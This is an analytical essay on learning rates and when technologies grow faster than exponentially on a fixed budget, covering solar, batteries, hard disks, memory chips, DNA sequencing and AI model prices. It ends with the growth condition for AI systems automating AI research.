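Inelastic demand can have the opposite effect. A technology with an exponent of 1.5 is well above the threshold, so its growth would accelerate on a fixed budget. But if its elasticity is 0.5, then bε is 0.75 and its growth slows down, because buyers spend part of their savings on something else.

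If falling prices caused all the growth in solar purchases, the elasticity would have to be 0.315/0.121, or about 2.6, which is almost exactly the value at which growth is exponential. The same totals also fit an elasticity of 1 with spending that rose by 0.194 a year for other reasons, such as subsidies or higher incomes. The two explanations imply different futures, but in both of them a larger budget paid for much of the growth.

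### The newest learning rates

The ITRPV's latest estimate of the learning rate for solar modules is 26.0 percent, up from 24.9 percent two editions earlier. The latest estimate uses prices from 1976 to 2025. A fit to prices from 2006 to 2025 alone gives 40.8 percent. For lithium-ion battery cells, Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* gives 18.9 percent, using prices from 1991 to 2018.

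| Technology | Learning rate | Exponent b | Doubling-time ratio on a fixed budget | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, 1976–2025 | 26.0% | 0.43 | 1.48 | 24.0 points |
| Solar modules, 2006–2025 | 40.8% | 0.76 | 1.18 | 9.2 points |
| Lithium-ion cells, 1991–2018 | 18.9% | 0.30 | 1.62 | 31.1 points |

Even the steepest of these slopes is below the threshold, and there are reasons to distrust it. It describes prices rather than costs, and Lafond and colleagues note that firms may set prices strategically, for instance to drive out competitors. The ITRPV also attributes large deviations from its long-run line to market fluctuations between 2003 and 2012, so a fit that starts in 2006 may be steep partly because the starting prices were unusual.

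By the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of solar modules a year, roughly twice what they shipped. The ITRPV lists overcapacity as one cause of the "tremendous price drop" in 2024, alongside market conditions and better technology. A manufacturer with idle machines may accept any price that covers materials and labour, even if it doesn't cover the cost of the factory, but the industry cannot sustain such prices. In 2025, after China regulated the market, module prices rose by about 9 percent, even though cumulative shipments grew.

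The ITRPV does not estimate how far prices fell below cost, but the effect on a learning rate depends mainly on the length of the period. If the true learning rate is 26 percent and prices at the end of the period are 25 percent below a sustainable level, the learning rate calculated from the first and last prices would appear to be 44.5 percent over one doubling. It would appear to be 28 percent over ten doublings, about as many as solar has had since the end of 2003. Selling below cost can therefore make a slope fitted to two or three years almost meaningless, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 26 and 40.8 percent.

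The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell by 8 percent in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). BloombergNEF credited overcapacity, intense competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate batteries. Packs for stationary storage, such as the batteries that back up power grids, fell by 45 percent to $70 per kilowatt-hour. Révolution Énergétique's *Les batteries au lithium n'ont jamais été aussi peu chères* describes a price war among Chinese manufacturers, whose capacity to make storage batteries was nearly double world demand. It also reports that BloombergNEF expected an average pack price of $105 per kilowatt-hour for 2026.

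Instead, the average rose to $117. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that this was only the second yearly increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Storage batteries rose by 23 percent to $89 as demand surged, while tariffs and more local production pushed up prices in North America. TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026) puts the overall increase at 5 percent after inflation. A learning curve fitted to storage batteries in 2024 and 2025 would have been very steep, but prices rose a year later.

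The longer record is more informative, but a learning rate depends on cumulative output as well as price. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* puts the average pack price at $1,474 in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall equal to 3.8 halvings. Batteries would have been at the threshold, where cost halves with each doubling of cumulative output, only if cumulative output had also doubled 3.8 times in those fifteen years. If it had grown by 27 percent a year, as solar installations did in the decade to 2024, it would have doubled 5.2 times. The exponent would then be 0.73, a learning rate of about 40 percent, and faster growth in output would make that rate lower.

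## Hard disks, transistors and memory chips: the measured technologies nearest the threshold

Hard disks, transistors and DRAM (the working memory of most computers) became cheaper far faster than solar panels, and their learning rates are much closer to 50 percent. Spending on transistors and DRAM grew for decades, as it did for solar. Spending on hard disks barely changed while yearly output grew by a factor of tens of thousands, so disks are the nearest known case of a technology growing on a fixed budget.

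The exponents in the table come from Lafond and colleagues. The standard errors are calculated from the noise in each series, assuming each year's deviation is independent. The last column applies the fixed-budget equation to ten doublings of cumulative output, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

| Technology | Years of data | Doublings covered | Exponent b | Standard error | Learning rate | Doubling-time ratio | Time for ten doublings |
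|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 19 | 16 | 0.911 | 0.14 | 47% | 1.06 | 13 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 31 | 0.849 | 0.06 | 44% | 1.11 | 17 years |
| DRAM | 37 | 33 | 0.680 | 0.10 | 38% | 1.25 | 33 years |

Two slow-growing chemicals, pentaerythritol and methanol, have exponents slightly closer to 1 than hard disks, at 0.95 and 0.92. But each chemical's cumulative output grew less than fourfold over the period of the data, whereas all three electronic products grew by about 80 to 90 percent a year. Fast growth also makes the electronics exponents less sensitive to outside progress. Outside progress of 2 percent a year is enough to explain most of the steep slopes among the chemicals but would add only about 0.03 to the electronics exponents, although outside progress in electronics may have been much faster.

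The exponents for transistors and DRAM are more than two standard errors below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Their output kept growing exponentially because annual spending rose by about 9 percent a year for transistors and 20 percent for DRAM. Near the threshold, small increases in spending produce much larger increases in output. With an exponent of 0.849, output eventually grows 6.6 times as fast as the budget, compared with 1.6 times for solar modules.

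### Hard disks on a nearly constant budget

Over the 19 years of data, the price of disk storage fell by an average of 0.593 a year in natural logarithms, or about 45 percent. Yearly production rose by 0.590, or about 80 percent. In total, price fell by a factor of about 43,000 and production rose by a factor of about 41,000, so yearly spending ended only about 5 percent below where it started. Cumulative output doubled every 14 months on average.

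On a fixed budget, an exponent of 0.911 would make each doubling take about 6 percent longer than the last. If 16 doublings fit into the same period, the first would take about 8 months and the last about 21. With an exponent of 1, each would take about 14 months. The averages are compatible with either path. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies, which is evidence against a large slowdown. But they describe the fits as ranging from very good to rather poor, and yearly growth in disk production typically differed from its average by about 30 percentage points.

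The exponent depends on the method. Dividing the average fall in price by the average growth of cumulative output, as in Sahal's identity, gives 0.975, a learning rate of 49 percent. The regression gives 0.911 because it puts more weight on years when cumulative output grew quickly. BCG gives a cost decline of about 50 percent per doubling for hard disks between 1980 and 2002. It puts the average cost of a gigabyte at $80,000 in 1984 and $6 in 2001, a fall of 13.7 halvings in 17 years. If cost halved with each doubling of cumulative output, output would also have doubled 13.7 times.

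The standard error is 0.14, so the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2, which corresponds to learning rates of 35 to 57 percent. The real uncertainty may be smaller, since unusually large price changes tended to reverse the following year, but 18 yearly changes are too few to measure that tendency well. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that technologies whose costs fall faster generally have noisier costs too, so short series like this one are least reliable for the technologies that improve fastest.

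More years of the same data would not show what caused the fall in price, because steady growth on a flat budget gives an apparent exponent of 1 whatever the cause. A true learning rate of 20 percent would fit the disk averages equally well if outside progress had cut prices by about a third every year. Such progress would be extraordinary in the chemical industry but less so for a product full of electronics, because the price of a transistor was falling by about 39 percent a year.

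### Drives or gigabytes, chips or bits

How close a technology appears to be to the threshold depends partly on what counts as a unit. Disk output can be counted in drives or gigabytes. The table of estimates by Lafond and colleagues doesn't list units, but the disk series almost certainly counts storage capacity, because production rose 41,000-fold. If manufacturers had started with 100,000 drives a year, they would have ended with an implausibly high 4 billion a year. DRAM production rose about six-billion-fold, which is plausible for bits but not for chips.

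Suppose that the number of drives grows at a rate n, the price of a drive falls at a rate p, and the capacity of a drive grows at a rate k. By Sahal's identity,

exponent per drive = p/n

exponent per gigabyte = (p + k)/(n + k)

If n is 10 percent a year, p is 5 percent and k is 50 percent, the exponent is 0.5 per drive and 0.92 per gigabyte. The same industry therefore has a learning rate of 29 percent when measured per drive and 47 percent when measured per gigabyte. When each drive improves quickly, k dominates both the numerator and the denominator and pulls the exponent towards 1.

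However, if growth is steady, changing the unit cannot move the exponent from one side of 1 to the other. Buyers spend the same amount whether an analyst counts drives or gigabytes, and the exponent is below 1 whenever spending is rising. In the example, spending rises by 5 percent a year on either measure.

The two measures also give consistent results for a fixed budget if experience is what makes drives bigger as well as cheaper. Gigabytes then double six times for each doubling in the number of drives. Each doubling of gigabytes takes about 6 percent longer than the last, which compounds to 41 percent over six doublings. An exponent of 0.5 implies the same 41 percent lengthening for each doubling of drives. Slow growth in the number of drives looks like nearly steady growth in gigabytes because each doubling of gigabytes corresponds to only a sixth of a doubling in drives.

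In memory chips, much of a steep slope can come from improvement in the product. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM chips, each defined by its capacity, using quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20 percent within a generation, about half the 38 percent for all generations together in the longer series.

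The difference comes from the switch to larger chips. Chip capacity quadrupled every three years for about two decades, according to a textbook passage quoted in Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. In logarithms, that is growth of 0.462 a year, while the price of a bit fell by 0.446 a year. If capacity had grown at that pace throughout, the average price of a chip would hardly have changed, and nearly all of the fall in the price of a bit would have come from putting more bits on each chip. Capacity grew more slowly from 1998, so the calculation is only approximate. Each generation of chips became much cheaper as firms made more of them, but the next generation started at a high price again.

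BCG describes a similar pattern as repeated jumps from one experience curve to the next. It distinguishes the experience that makes an existing product cheaper from the experience a company needs to create new ones. If a fixed budget bought only one generation of chips, cost would fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, and each doubling would take 1.6 times as long as the last. Staying on the steeper long-run curve requires new generations of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation did little to lower the cost of the next, so the long-run exponent probably overstates how much extra production lowers the price of memory.

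Other changes in quality are harder to quantify. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern integrated circuit may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. Counting transistors treats the two as equal, so if later ones are faster or use less power, their price overstates the cost of a given amount of computing. Estimates also differ widely for laser diodes, the small lasers in disc players and optical cables. BCG reports that their cost fell by 40 to 45 percent per doubling, while Lafond and colleagues have an exponent of 0.27, a learning rate of 17 percent. BCG's prices, however, run from about $30,000 for fibre amplifiers in the early 1980s to $1.30 for unpackaged CD lasers in 1999, which are very different products.

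### A century of accelerating performance

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) presents the strongest statistical evidence that computing has improved superexponentially. It uses data that Koh and Magee collected on storing, transmitting and calculating with information. For each of these three tasks, one series measures performance and another measures performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the calculation data run from mechanical calculators to computers built from integrated circuits.

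The analysis includes only record values, meaning the best performance achieved up to each date. Nagy and colleagues fitted these records with the formula

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. When λ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily to zero and performance becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated λ was negative in all six series, and in every case they could reject the exponential statistically. Their estimates of the date of infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

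A fixed budget with an exponent above 1 would produce the same kind of curve. If performance per dollar is the inverse of unit cost, an exponent b corresponds to a λ of 1/b − 1, so a λ of −0.2 would match an exponent of 1.25. But the six series include no figures for output or spending, and their acceleration could have other causes. Growing investment, for example, could have sped up progress even with an exponent well below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, cost would fall by 5 percent a year when cumulative output grew by 10 percent a year, and by 21 percent a year when it grew by 60 percent.

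The 2011 paper does not attribute the superexponential fall in cost to accelerating production. Its appendix instead offers a model, without production or spending, in which an innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last of them is complete. The cost of a technology depends on the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date. Under certain assumptions, this leads to the fitted formula, and a negative λ corresponds to a date by which arrival is certain. The later paper by Nagy and colleagues comes closer to the production explanation. It notes that if output began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, whereas a simple time trend would not. It cites the superexponential series as a reason to expect Wright's law to do better over long periods. Testing whether accelerating production explains the series would require a century of production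 figures.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Nagy and colleagues tried two alternatives to the smooth power formula, one with two exponential periods separated by a break and another in which the growth rate grows exponentially. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-period version did better than the power formula in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to rank the candidates. Two exponential periods would mean that progress sped up once, perhaps when one technology replaced another, rather than with each doubling. Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, had earlier found a major break around the Second World War.

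Because the records pass from one technology to the next, a series can accelerate even if no single technology in it does. Spending on punch cards would never have moved magnetic disks down their cost curve. Within silicon chips, the pace slowed early on. In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of transistors in a given area would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years.

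### Slower price falls and the shortage of 2026

Progress in chips has become slower and more expensive. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes the same change in the number of components per chip, from doubling every year to every 18 months and then every two years. If the price of a chip had stayed constant, the price of a component would have fallen by 50 percent a year at first and by 29 percent a year at the end. According to the textbook passage that Rieber quotes, the capacity of new DRAM chips doubled every two years after 1998, then only once from 2006 to 2010. The price of DRAM capacity also began to fall more slowly.

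Unit prices do not show the rising cost of factories. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a semiconductor plant doubles every three years. Spending on transistors grew 9 percent a year, so it took about eight years to double. An industry can cope with this for a while by building fewer and larger plants, but on a fixed budget the price of a single new plant would eventually exceed buyers' total spending. The smooth equation leaves this out because it assumes that money can always buy progress in small amounts.

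BGR's *This Is What A 5MB Hard Drive Cost In The 1980s* (2026) reports that, despite the component shortages of 2026, one-terabyte solid-state drives, which store data on memory chips, still sold for less than $200, or 20 cents per gigabyte. Apple's first hard drive cost about $700,000 per gigabyte in 1981. Over those 45 years, the cost of storage halved about every two years. At that average rate, a shortage that doubled the price would undo only about two years of progress.

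A price spike can still distort a learning rate badly if the data cover only a few years. Suppose DRAM prices fell and output grew at their historical rates until a shortage doubled the price at the end of the series. In a 36-year series, the estimated exponent would drop from 0.70 to 0.67. In a three-year series, it would drop to 0.34, reducing the estimated learning rate from 38 percent to 21 percent.

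AI chips also complicate the choice of unit because they use high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM that buyers value for speed as well as capacity. Stanford's regularly updated *Memory Prices* lists the price of this memory both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The figures are analysts' estimates, because manufacturers sell it under confidential contracts. If high-bandwidth memory becomes a larger share of the industry's output, a learning curve based on the retail price per gigabyte will reflect less of what buyers pay for.

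The decline in hard disk prices has slowed the most clearly. Prices had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, and Rieber found them comparatively flat in the years just after. According to Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, the average price this online storage company paid per gigabyte fell from 11.4 cents in 2009 to 1.4 cents in November 2022, or about 15 percent a year. The floods do not explain the whole slowdown, because prices were falling at almost the same yearly pace long after the factories had recovered. Klein (2017), in *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*, reports a fall of 26 percent in the two years to January 2017. Adjusting for inflation would raise these rates of decline by only a few percentage points.

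A slower fall in price doesn't by itself mean a lower learning rate, because output growth may have slowed too. From 2009 to 2022, the price halved almost exactly three times. Disks would have been at the threshold in those years if cumulative capacity had risen only eightfold, or three doublings, and below it if capacity had risen more.

The fixed-budget equation predicts some slowdown for an exponent of 0.911, but not this much. Between BCG's price for 2001 and Backblaze's for 2022, a gigabyte became about 430 times cheaper, which on that curve requires cumulative output to rise about 770-fold. Growth on a constant budget would then be a little over half as fast as before, and the price would still be falling by about 28 percent a year. It was observed to fall by only 15 percent a year, so spending on disks shrank, the learning curve flattened, or outside progress weakened. Hard disks may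 have met the condition for superexponential growth in the 1980s and 1990s, when their learning rate was close enough to 50 percent that the data cannot exclude it. But there is no clear sign that their doubling times shortened, and transistors and DRAM did not meet the condition even in their best-documented decades.

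## DNA sequencing and the use of AI models: fast price falls, poorly known volumes

The cost of sequencing a human genome (reading the order of its chemical letters, or bases) fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2022, nearly as fast as hard disk prices have fallen historically. By most measures, the price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen faster still. Unlike hard disks, neither technology has a record of output to compare with its price. Lafond and colleagues dropped DNA sequencing from their dataset because they had no production data for it, and AI companies do not publish running totals of the work their models have done at each level of ability.

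Even when volumes are poorly known, the fall in price shows how much output growth would rule a technology out. By Sahal's identity, a technology whose price fell 100-fold is above the threshold only if its cumulative output rose less than 100-fold.

### The cost of a genome

The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 100,000-fold between September 2001 and May 2022 at centres funded by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), according to the institute's figures, which DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces. That is 16.6 halvings, or one every 15 months. Newer prices come from sellers. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) promotes a genome for less than $100, which would add more than three halvings in about two years.

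The official figures cover only production costs. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, they include labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of the machines spread over three years, but leave out project management, most data analysis and the development of better sequencing technology. A fixed budget that also covered that development would have bought fewer genomes. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, write that users of NHGRI's cost graph give little attention to how its measures changed over time.

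The largest change came around the start of 2008. Up to October 2007, the series gives the cost of Sanger sequencing, the method that produced the first human genome. From January 2008, it gives the cost of sequencing on second-generation machines, which read many fragments of DNA in parallel. Most of these machines read shorter fragments, typically 75 to 150 bases compared with 500 to 600 for Sanger, so a laboratory has to read the genome more times to piece the fragments together. NHGRI assumes that Sanger machines read each genome six times and that the most common newer machines read it 30 times.

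The raw sequence needed for one human genome, which has about 3 billion bases, rose from 18 billion bases to 90 billion. The cost per base therefore fell five times as much as the cost per genome, about 500,000-fold, or 18.9 halvings. Since 2008, the figures for cost per genome have also been for an easier task, because they are based on the assumption that laboratories can compare their fragments with an existing human genome, which the first sequencing projects did not have.

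### Counting genomes or counting bases

Researchers had sequenced roughly one human genome by 2001. With that as the starting point, sequencing was at the threshold if cumulative output had reached 100,000 genomes by 2022. Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project alone aimed to sequence that many, so the worldwide total was probably higher and the exponent below 1.

A count of bases starts from a larger stock, because laboratories had also sequenced other organisms and many fragments of human DNA. The table shows the effect of this larger stock. The totals for 2022 and the earlier stocks are illustrative, and the calculation treats all later sequencing as human genomes read 30 times over.

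| Human genomes sequenced by 2022 | b, counting genomes from the first | b, counting bases, earlier stock worth 10 genomes | b, counting bases, earlier stock worth 100 genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.54 |
| 1 million | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 10 million | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

These exponents correspond to learning rates between 39 and 66 percent. Counting bases instead of genomes does not by itself move sequencing past the 50 percent threshold, for the same reason that counting gigabytes instead of drives does not move disks past it. The difference comes from the size of the earlier stock, which is the hardest part of the record to reconstruct. A count of genomes also leaves out exome sequencing, a cheaper procedure that reads only the few percent of the genome richest in known information, even though laboratories doing it gained experience with the same machines.

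### How a new method steepens the slope

Fitting a learning curve across a change of method counts the savings from the new method as if they came from accumulated output. Suppose a technology has a learning rate of 20 percent, and a new method cuts its cost 100-fold after five doublings of cumulative output. Over ten doublings, learning accounts for 3.2 halvings of cost and the new method for 6.6. An analyst who used only the first and last figures would calculate an exponent of 0.99, just below the threshold of 1.

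On a fixed budget, however, this technology grows very differently from one at the threshold. If the first doubling takes one year, the fifth takes 6.6 years. The new method cuts the sixth to 38 days, but each doubling after that again takes 60 percent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes about eight months. Without another new method, the twentieth would take 76 years.

Output may have caused the change of method indirectly. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument by Sinclair and co-authors that experience leads firms to expect more production, which gives them a reason to invest in research. If so, a large market for Sanger sequencing would have encouraged the development of its replacement. But Lafond and colleagues also cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve a great deal before there is much production experience. When a method improves mainly in the laboratory,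 buying more of the old product does little to speed up the development of the new one.

### The price of a fixed level of AI ability

Companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index 2025 on the price of models as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. A million tokens cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of about 286-fold, or 8.2 halvings, in 23 months.

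| Growth in cumulative tokens at GPT-3.5 level | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 1.45 | 63% |
| 100-fold | 1.23 | 57% |
| 286-fold | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.82 | 43% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.61 | 35% |

A 286-fold rise in cumulative output is not implausible for a product that had barely gone on sale. If such models had produced only one month's worth of tokens by November 2022, at the rate of use then, monthly use would have had to grow by 18 percent a month, or about sevenfold a year, to produce that rise. If they had already produced a year's worth, monthly use would have had to grow by 34 percent a month, or 34-fold a year. As with sequencing, the answer depends heavily on how much had already been produced.

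It also depends on which tokens count. Tokens from much better models also meet the GPT-3.5 standard, and counting them would include most of the growth in AI use since 2022. Counting only tokens from models close to GPT-3.5 would give a lower total, because many customers have switched to better models. If spending on models close to GPT-3.5 fell as those customers left, the exponent could be above 1 even while total AI use was growing rapidly.

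GPT-3.5 is one of several possible reference points. The research organisation Epoch AI tracked the price of matching past leading models on six benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and found that it fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last.

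These prices often fall in steps. For example, matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022, after a price cut. By March 2023 it cost $2 with a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 68 percent on the test, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much of the decline comes from new models replacing old ones. Zhu compared 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Adjusted for ability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while prices for models already on sale fell by about 7 percent a year. Half of the adjusted decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The adjusted price did not fall in the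 first seven months of 2026.

The estimate of 40 percent is sensitive to method. Zhu's central estimates range from 29 to 59 percent a year, depending on how he treats errors in the ability scores and whether he keeps six benchmarks that show signs of having leaked into training data. Removing those benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the estimated gaps in ability between them, and the price index depends on those gaps.

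### Price per token and price per finished task

A customer usually wants an answer or a working program rather than tokens. The price of a finished task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, which can change a great deal. Reasoning models, for instance, write out long intermediate working before they answer, so such a model can have a lower price per token than an older one and still cost more per question.

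Suppose the price per token falls tenfold in a year while cumulative tokens rise 20-fold. The exponent per token is 0.77, a learning rate of 41 percent. If the average task now takes five times as many tokens, the price of a task has only halved and the number of tasks has risen fourfold. The exponent per task is then 0.5, a learning rate of 29 percent.

Two groups have measured the cost of a benchmark run directly, by taking into account the number of tokens it used. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token counts with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models offering the best value. The rate varied with how hard the score was to reach. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only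 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Epoch AI's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023, based on the cheapest model that reaches each score on five benchmarks. In its main example, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, answered about 81 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004. On a logarithmic scale, this 13-fold annual fall is about four times as fast as the fall in DNA sequencing prices. However, Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the AI prices shown for years before 2023 are extrapolations.

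Epoch's 13-fold fall is larger than Zhu's 40 percent (1.7-fold) fall partly because the studies measure different things. Epoch assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. But even for the cheapest models of above-median ability in Zhu's data, the price per token fell by only 37 percent a year. Some of the remaining difference may come from newer models needing fewer tokens to reach the same score.

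Zhu's data do not show whether the price per task rose or fell. An earlier version of the paper reported a result, but the later version withdraws it. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The resulting estimates also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so they do not contradict Epoch's result.

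These figures all hold ability constant, but the cost of the best available performance has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark on the leading model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain this with a hypothetical case in which computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, so the cost of the best score rises tenfold. If output means tasks done by the best model available, the price has risen with experience and the exponent is negative.

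They also estimated how fast scores improve when the cost of a benchmark run stays constant. Among the best-value models, progress on GPQA Diamond slowed to about half its usual pace. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

Redwood Research takes a more favourable view of rising costs, arguing that each task costs more because models now complete longer tasks. It compares the cost with what a person would charge for the same work. On tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, the models cost about 3 percent as much as human labour, and this share has not risen as the models have improved.

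### Pairing the prices with a rough volume

Computing capacity is a crude substitute for the missing token counts. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. This estimate covers what the chips could do with a given model. Better software also reduces the computing needed for the same work, by about threefold a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. If all the capacity went to tasks of unchanged difficulty, output could therefore grow about 13.8-fold a year.

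The table combines these two growth rates with four estimates of the fall in price. It assumes steady growth, so cumulative output grows at the same rate as yearly output. Its figures come from somewhat different years.

| Price measure | Fall per year | b if output grows 4.6-fold a year | b if output grows 13.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, adjusted for ability, whole market | 1.7-fold | 0.33 | 0.19 |
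| Given score on GPQA Diamond, best-value models | 5.3-fold | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Given score on five benchmarks, cheapest model | 13-fold | 1.68 | 0.98 |
| Token, at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 2.42 | 1.41 |

The exponents run from 0.19 to 2.42, which correspond to learning rates of 13 and 81 percent. Better token counts would narrow this range only partly, because the choice of price measure alone moves the exponent across the threshold. The steepest slopes also come from following the cheapest model at a single level of ability, while capacity serves every level. Output at that one level may have grown much faster or slower than the total.

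### What a fixed budget would have bought

Even an exponent reliably above 1 would not show that customers' purchases had made AI cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices by comparing all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They attribute the slower fall in open-weight prices to technology and the difference between the two groups to competition.

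For GPQA Diamond, the estimates imply that better algorithms account for about 70 percent of the halvings in cost, cheaper computing for 21 percent and competition for 9 percent. For a mathematics benchmark, the shares are 48, 15 and 37 percent. The statistical ranges are wide, and "algorithms" here covers everything from better training data to small models trained to imitate large ones. Training efficiency has its own learning curve, with research rather than use as the input.

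Better chips cannot explain much of the early price fall. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, but it stayed nearly flat until mid-2024. By then, most of the period of GPT-3.5's 286-fold price decline had passed.

Competition can lower prices quickly, but only until the profit margin is gone. If a company initially charges five times its cost, competition can contribute at most a fivefold fall, or 2.3 halvings, however much its customers buy. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* recounts Epoch's finding that the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. This slowdown would fit a shrinking profit margin. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new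 level can briefly charge a premium, though they did not test this explanation.

Meanwhile, the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to another Epoch estimate in the same article. Epoch also puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Some of this money pays for research and training that aim at new levels of ability but also make old levels cheaper.

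At the other extreme, suppose that use does nothing to lower the price and that research, chips and competition cause the whole 13-fold yearly fall. A fixed budget would still double the cumulative number of finished tasks about every three months in the long run. For DNA sequencing, the historical fall in cost would give a doubling every 15 months. Growth would be rapid in both cases but would not accelerate, and if research stopped lowering the price, the same budget would buy the same amount of work every year.

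## AI research on a fixed stock of chips: the condition and the estimates

Better algorithms explain much of the fall in the price of AI, and they come from research rather than use. Until recently, people did nearly all of that research. If AI systems take it over, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further gains. The stock of chips then corresponds to the fixed budget, and the condition for acceleration is the same as for a product on a learning curve.

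Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality a given number of chips can do in a year. Let R be the cumulative research input, all the research anyone has done on the software so far. Suppose that

A is proportional to R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research per year is proportional to A, so

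dR/dt is proportional to R^r

This is the fixed-budget equation with R in place of cumulative output and r in place of b. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson give a simple example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, and the third, at 18 papers, lasts four and a half.

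In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Automated researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the doubling-time ratio is 2^(1/r − 1). A fixed number of human researchers doesn't speed up, so their ratio is 2^(1/r), which is above 1 however large r is, and their progress always slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month in every case.

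| r | Doubling-time ratio, AI research on fixed chips | Time for ten doublings | Doubling-time ratio, fixed number of people | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 2.38 | 350 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 1.78 | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 1.41 | 6.2 years |

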